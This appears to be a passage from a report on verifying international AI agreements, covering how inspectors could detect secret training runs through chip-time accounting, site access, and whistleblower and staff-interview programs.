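*Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats detecting a hidden training run as a separate problem from finding hidden data centers. Inspectors would need fast meters, readings from the chips or reliable logs to detect such a run.

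One approach Scher and Thiergart describe is to account for the chips' time. The operator declares what its chips were used for, inspectors check those claims, and both sides calculate whether enough unexplained time remains for a prohibited run. The accounts would have to be very accurate. A 90-day run on 100,000 H100-equivalents uses 216 million chip-hours, while Colossus 2 has about 12.9 billion H100-equivalent hours available in a year. If inspectors couldn't account for just 2% of that time, the unexplained hours would be enough for the whole run.

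Knowing the site gives observers a big advantage because they can ask for access to a specific building. If the operator refuses, the observers at least know which building they are uncertain about.

### Insiders

Someone who works on a secret run may know its purpose and the location of other sites, which satellite images can't show. Rahman considers whistleblower programs among the best countermeasures to dispersed training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence as three separate ways to verify an agreement, and treats satellite images only as a supplement. But it describes the effectiveness of all three as unclear, since whistleblowing and interviews depend on how many people are involved, how loyal they are and how well they can lie.

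Financial rewards for whistleblowers can work well when a government wants the information. Wasil and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties that result from their reports. In one case, three people shared $83 million for reporting that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customer funds. Similar rewards could give an AI company's employees an incentive to report a run that broke domestic law.

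If the government itself is hiding the run, it could stop employees from contacting foreign inspectors, so Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews. An agreement would have to guarantee inspectors access to employees, and employees would have to believe they could speak safely.

A run is harder to keep secret when more people know about it. If 1,000 people knew enough to expose a run, and each had an independent 0.1% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is 63%. With 100 such people, it would be about 10%. Splitting a run across twenty sites would probably require more staff than using one, but most of the staff might know only about their own site. The chances also aren't independent, because a government that punishes informers can make everyone less likely to speak.
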